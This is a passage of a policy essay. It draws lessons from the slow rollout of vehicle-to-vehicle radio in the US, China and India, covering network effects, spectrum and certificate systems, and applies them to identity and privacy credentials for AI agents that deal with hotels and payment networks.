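V2V works only when both cars have a compatible radio. If a share *p* of cars have the same kind of radio, two cars that meet at random can communicate with probability *p*². At 4%, that is 0.16%, or one meeting in 625. If half of all cars have a radio but are split evenly between two incompatible kinds, the probability is 0.25² + 0.25², or 12.5%, instead of 25%.

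| Share of cars with a radio | Pairs that can communicate, one kind of radio | Two incompatible kinds, split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

China's 4% is a share of new cars, so the share of all cars on the road is probably lower. Even a strict mandate would take years to raise that share. If it covers only new cars and owners replace one car in 15 each year, a third of cars will have the radio after five years, and 11% of pairs of cars will be able to communicate. After ten years, 44% of pairs will be able to.

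The formula applies only if equipped cars are spread evenly. Suppose 4% of a country's cars have the radio, but they are all in a few cities that together have a fifth of all its cars. Then 20% of the cars in those cities have the radio, and 4% of pairs of cars there can communicate. This is a good argument for concentrating on pilot cities, as China has done with 20 cities since 2024.

The radio's value to a buyer is proportional to *p*, the share of other cars that can warn her, rather than to *p*². Suppose, using invented numbers, that V2V would be worth €500 to her over the life of the car if everyone had it, and that the radio costs €60. At 4% adoption, the radio is worth only €20 to her, so she shouldn't buy it. It becomes worth the price at 12%, but adoption won't get there if every buyer reasons the same way.

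Her purchase would also help other drivers. If 1,000 other cars have radios, hers creates 1,000 new pairs of cars that can warn each other. She pays the whole price of her radio but gets only half of the benefit, because the other driver in each pair gets the rest. This is why a mandate can leave everyone better off even though almost nobody would buy a radio on their own.

Messages from traffic lights avoid most of this problem. If a quarter of junctions have the equipment, a driver with a radio gets warnings there even if no other car has one. The American plan's emphasis on junctions therefore makes sense, though it does little to prevent collisions between cars on an open road.

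### Which causes mattered

For the United States, NHTSA's own explanation, rival radios and lost spectrum, is well supported. About 20 automotive organisations commented on proposals to share the band, and the general view was that NHTSA would have to revisit its mandate if the band changed. But this can't be the full explanation, because NHTSA didn't finish the rule in the nearly four years between its proposal and the FCC's decision. NHTSA had made the proposal eight days before a change of president, though it doesn't mention politics in its withdrawal notice.

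Carmakers had hardly used the spectrum available to them since 1999, which was one of the FCC's reasons for taking most of it away. Slow adoption and the spectrum problem therefore each contributed to the other.

China is the best test of how much certainty about spectrum and technology would have helped. It reserved a band for C-V2X in October 2018 and stayed with that one technology, yet nearly eight years later only 4% of new passenger cars had C-V2X. Such certainty may be necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough to make carmakers install the technology widely.

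In China, 范 reports that carmakers won't pay for C-V2X while the standards are voluntary. An executive at a company that sells the equipment, who has an interest in calling it cheap, said that its cost had fallen very low but that some carmakers think a big screen sells more cars. In India, Autocar India quotes earlier estimates of 5,000 to 7,000 rupees a vehicle, which would add 5% to 7% to the price of a 100,000-rupee motorcycle. Cost matters mainly because early buyers get so little in return. In the invented example above, even halving the price to €30 wouldn't persuade anyone to buy at 4% adoption.

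Privacy objections were common but probably not decisive. NHTSA received 492 comments on the American proposal, more than 350 of them from individuals, according to the Federal Register notice. Most of the individuals worried about privacy, cybersecurity or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, while most organisations supported a mandate. NHTSA didn't give privacy as a reason for withdrawing the proposal. Nothing in the notice suggests that the proposal's unpopularity influenced the decision, though it may have.

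There is least evidence on whether the lack of an operator for the certificate authorities delayed deployment. Funding an operator is certainly a problem, because a buyer pays for a car once, but the car needs new certificates for as long as it is on the road. At $1 a car each year, the 300 million vehicles that the SCMS designers planned for would cost $300 million a year. The American plan leaves the job to private credential providers. But few carmakers got far enough for this cost to matter, so it is more likely to delay the next stage of deployment than to explain the delay so far.

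### Did the certificates themselves cause the delay?

The complexity of the SCMS is one possible cause of the delay. The system needs several organisations that mustn't collude, and cars have to keep secret keys safe for years. A simpler system with one issuer would have been easier to set up.

Evidence from China also suggests that the design wasn't the main obstacle. *Security Certificate Management System for V2V Communication in China* compares draft Chinese standards with American ones and finds that China's PKI has a similar architecture to the SCMS. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese cars a year now come with C-V2X, and the carmakers that hold back complain about cost and sales. NHTSA didn't list the certificates among its reasons for withdrawal either.

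The comparison has limits, because a system with a similar architecture may be much simpler to operate. There is better evidence that the institutions around the certificates are slow. The American plan's goal is for two SCMS providers to have shown by 2028, ten years after Brecht and colleagues published the design, that their systems work together. North America also lacked a common certificate policy as late as 2025. In India, the credential system could become the bottleneck if the mandate goes ahead on time, because the radios need trusted certificates to be useful. ARAI considers a radio without them worse than useless, because drivers would rely on warnings that an attacker could fake.

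If India's date slips because nobody has set up the authorities, that would be the first clear case of credentials delaying V2X by themselves.

### Why agents should be faster

A hotel that asks agents for credentials benefits as soon as one agent complies, even if no other hotel asks and no other agent has a credential. For example, the hotel can let that agent hold a room without a deposit, because it knows whom to block if something goes wrong. The agent benefits too, since it avoids the deposit. The hotel's benefit grows in proportion to *p*, the share of agents with credentials.

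If only 4% of honest agents have credentials, a hotel that turns away agents without them loses 96% of its honest agent customers. A hotel should therefore start by rewarding credentials and require them only once most honest agents have them. Carmakers had no comparable reward to offer their first buyers.

Agents also change faster than cars. A developer can give credentials to all its customers' agents in one software update, without waiting 15 years for old ones to wear out. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests.

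But some parts of the system still depend on how many participants they have, as V2V does. A shared list of banned agents is useful only if several hotels contribute to it. More importantly, a private credential hides its holder among the other people who use it, so privacy requires many users, even though identification works with just one.

### Where agent credentials stand in late 2026

Public directories are still small. Few organisations publish an agent card that a standard client can read, according to API Evangelist's August count. It covers only agents that offer a service, and many companies run agents without publishing a card.

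Payment companies have moved sooner than most, since they lose money to fraud. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under the protocol, approved shopping agents sign their requests to merchants and can include details that help a merchant recognise a returning customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced six months earlier, gives registered agents their own payment tokens. Merchants already depend on both networks, so either company could spread its scheme much faster than a new issuer could, but neither set out to stop merchants from recognising customers.

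Standards bodies are also further along with identification than with privacy. The IETF already has a standard for signing web requests, and its working groups are adapting such tools to bots and agents. NIST, the US standards institute, consulted in early 2026 on applying existing identity standards to agents. Among the privacy-preserving designs, work on ARC has stalled and the newer ones are early drafts. The session on tracing delegation at the IETF's November 2026 meeting was exploratory, so a finished standard is probably years away.

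Governments want identification for their own agents too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a speech by Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer. Under the "zero trust" approach to security, a system trusts no user or device automatically and gives each as little access as possible. Cossa said agents had reversed this, because people now give them everything they need to work independently. He called for a common identity system and said his office planned to start testing tools in the fall.

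He was talking about AI agents inside government. An intelligence agency has good reason to record which of its agents opened which file, and those agents have no private customer to protect. The case for identifying them is little help in deciding whether a traveller's agent should identify itself to 40 hotels. The danger is that suppliers will build one product for both uses.

The law mostly requires disclosing that an agent is an AI, which is weaker than identifying it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. An agent can comply with either law by saying that it is an AI, without saying which one or whose. Both laws concern disclosure to people, so they don't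 clearly apply when the traveller's agent talks only to a hotel's software. Chinese law also doesn't yet require a link between an agent and a person.

### Could identification become permanent?

If hotels adopt identifying credentials now, they may have little reason to replace them when private ones are ready. A fixed identifier helps a hotel with fraud checks, marketing and setting prices for particular customers. Once its software depends on that identifier, the hotel would have to spend money and lose useful data to switch to unlinkable credentials, while the traveller would get the benefit.

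Web cookies are a discouraging precedent. In January 2020, Google announced that within two years its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between sites. It gave up the plan in 2024. Google could have ended support in an ordinary software update. The obstacles were advertisers and publishers who depended on the cookies, and competition regulators who feared that removing them would strengthen Google. So the fact that agents are easy to update doesn't mean that anyone will update them to be more private.

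The FCC could abandon DSRC because so few cars had it. Slow adoption made it easier to change course and left time to improve the technology. Agent identity schemes may not get that time if one payment network or booking platform can bring millions of agents into a scheme within a year.

There is a serious case for starting with simple identification anyway. Hotels are dealing with agents now, and the private designs have had little testing. A business that waits for them must meanwhile either trust every agent or block them all. Both choices hurt honest travellers, and blocking hurts them more. Many agents, such as a hotel's own booking agent, should identify themselves in any case. Running a simple system would also show which frauds occur and whether the elaborate private designs can deal with them.

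ARAI takes the opposite view for cars and calls for the privacy and misbehaviour systems to be in place from the start. That requirement is reasonable for a radio that stays in a vehicle for 15 years and broadcasts its position to everyone nearby. It is too strict for agents, because their software is easier to change and their users can often choose what to reveal.

The order in which identifiers are adopted matters. If hotels begin by asking for the signature of the company that runs the agent, they have someone to complain to, and the signature doesn't distinguish the traveller from the company's many other customers. If they begin by asking for a permanent number for each agent or person, they will build their records around it. A standard could prevent much of this by letting an agent use a different key at each hotel from the start, which needs no new cryptography. Operator signatures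 favour large companies, because the signature of someone who runs her own agent identifies her alone. She would need an independent issuer that hotels also accept, and this should be required before hotels settle on a few large companies.
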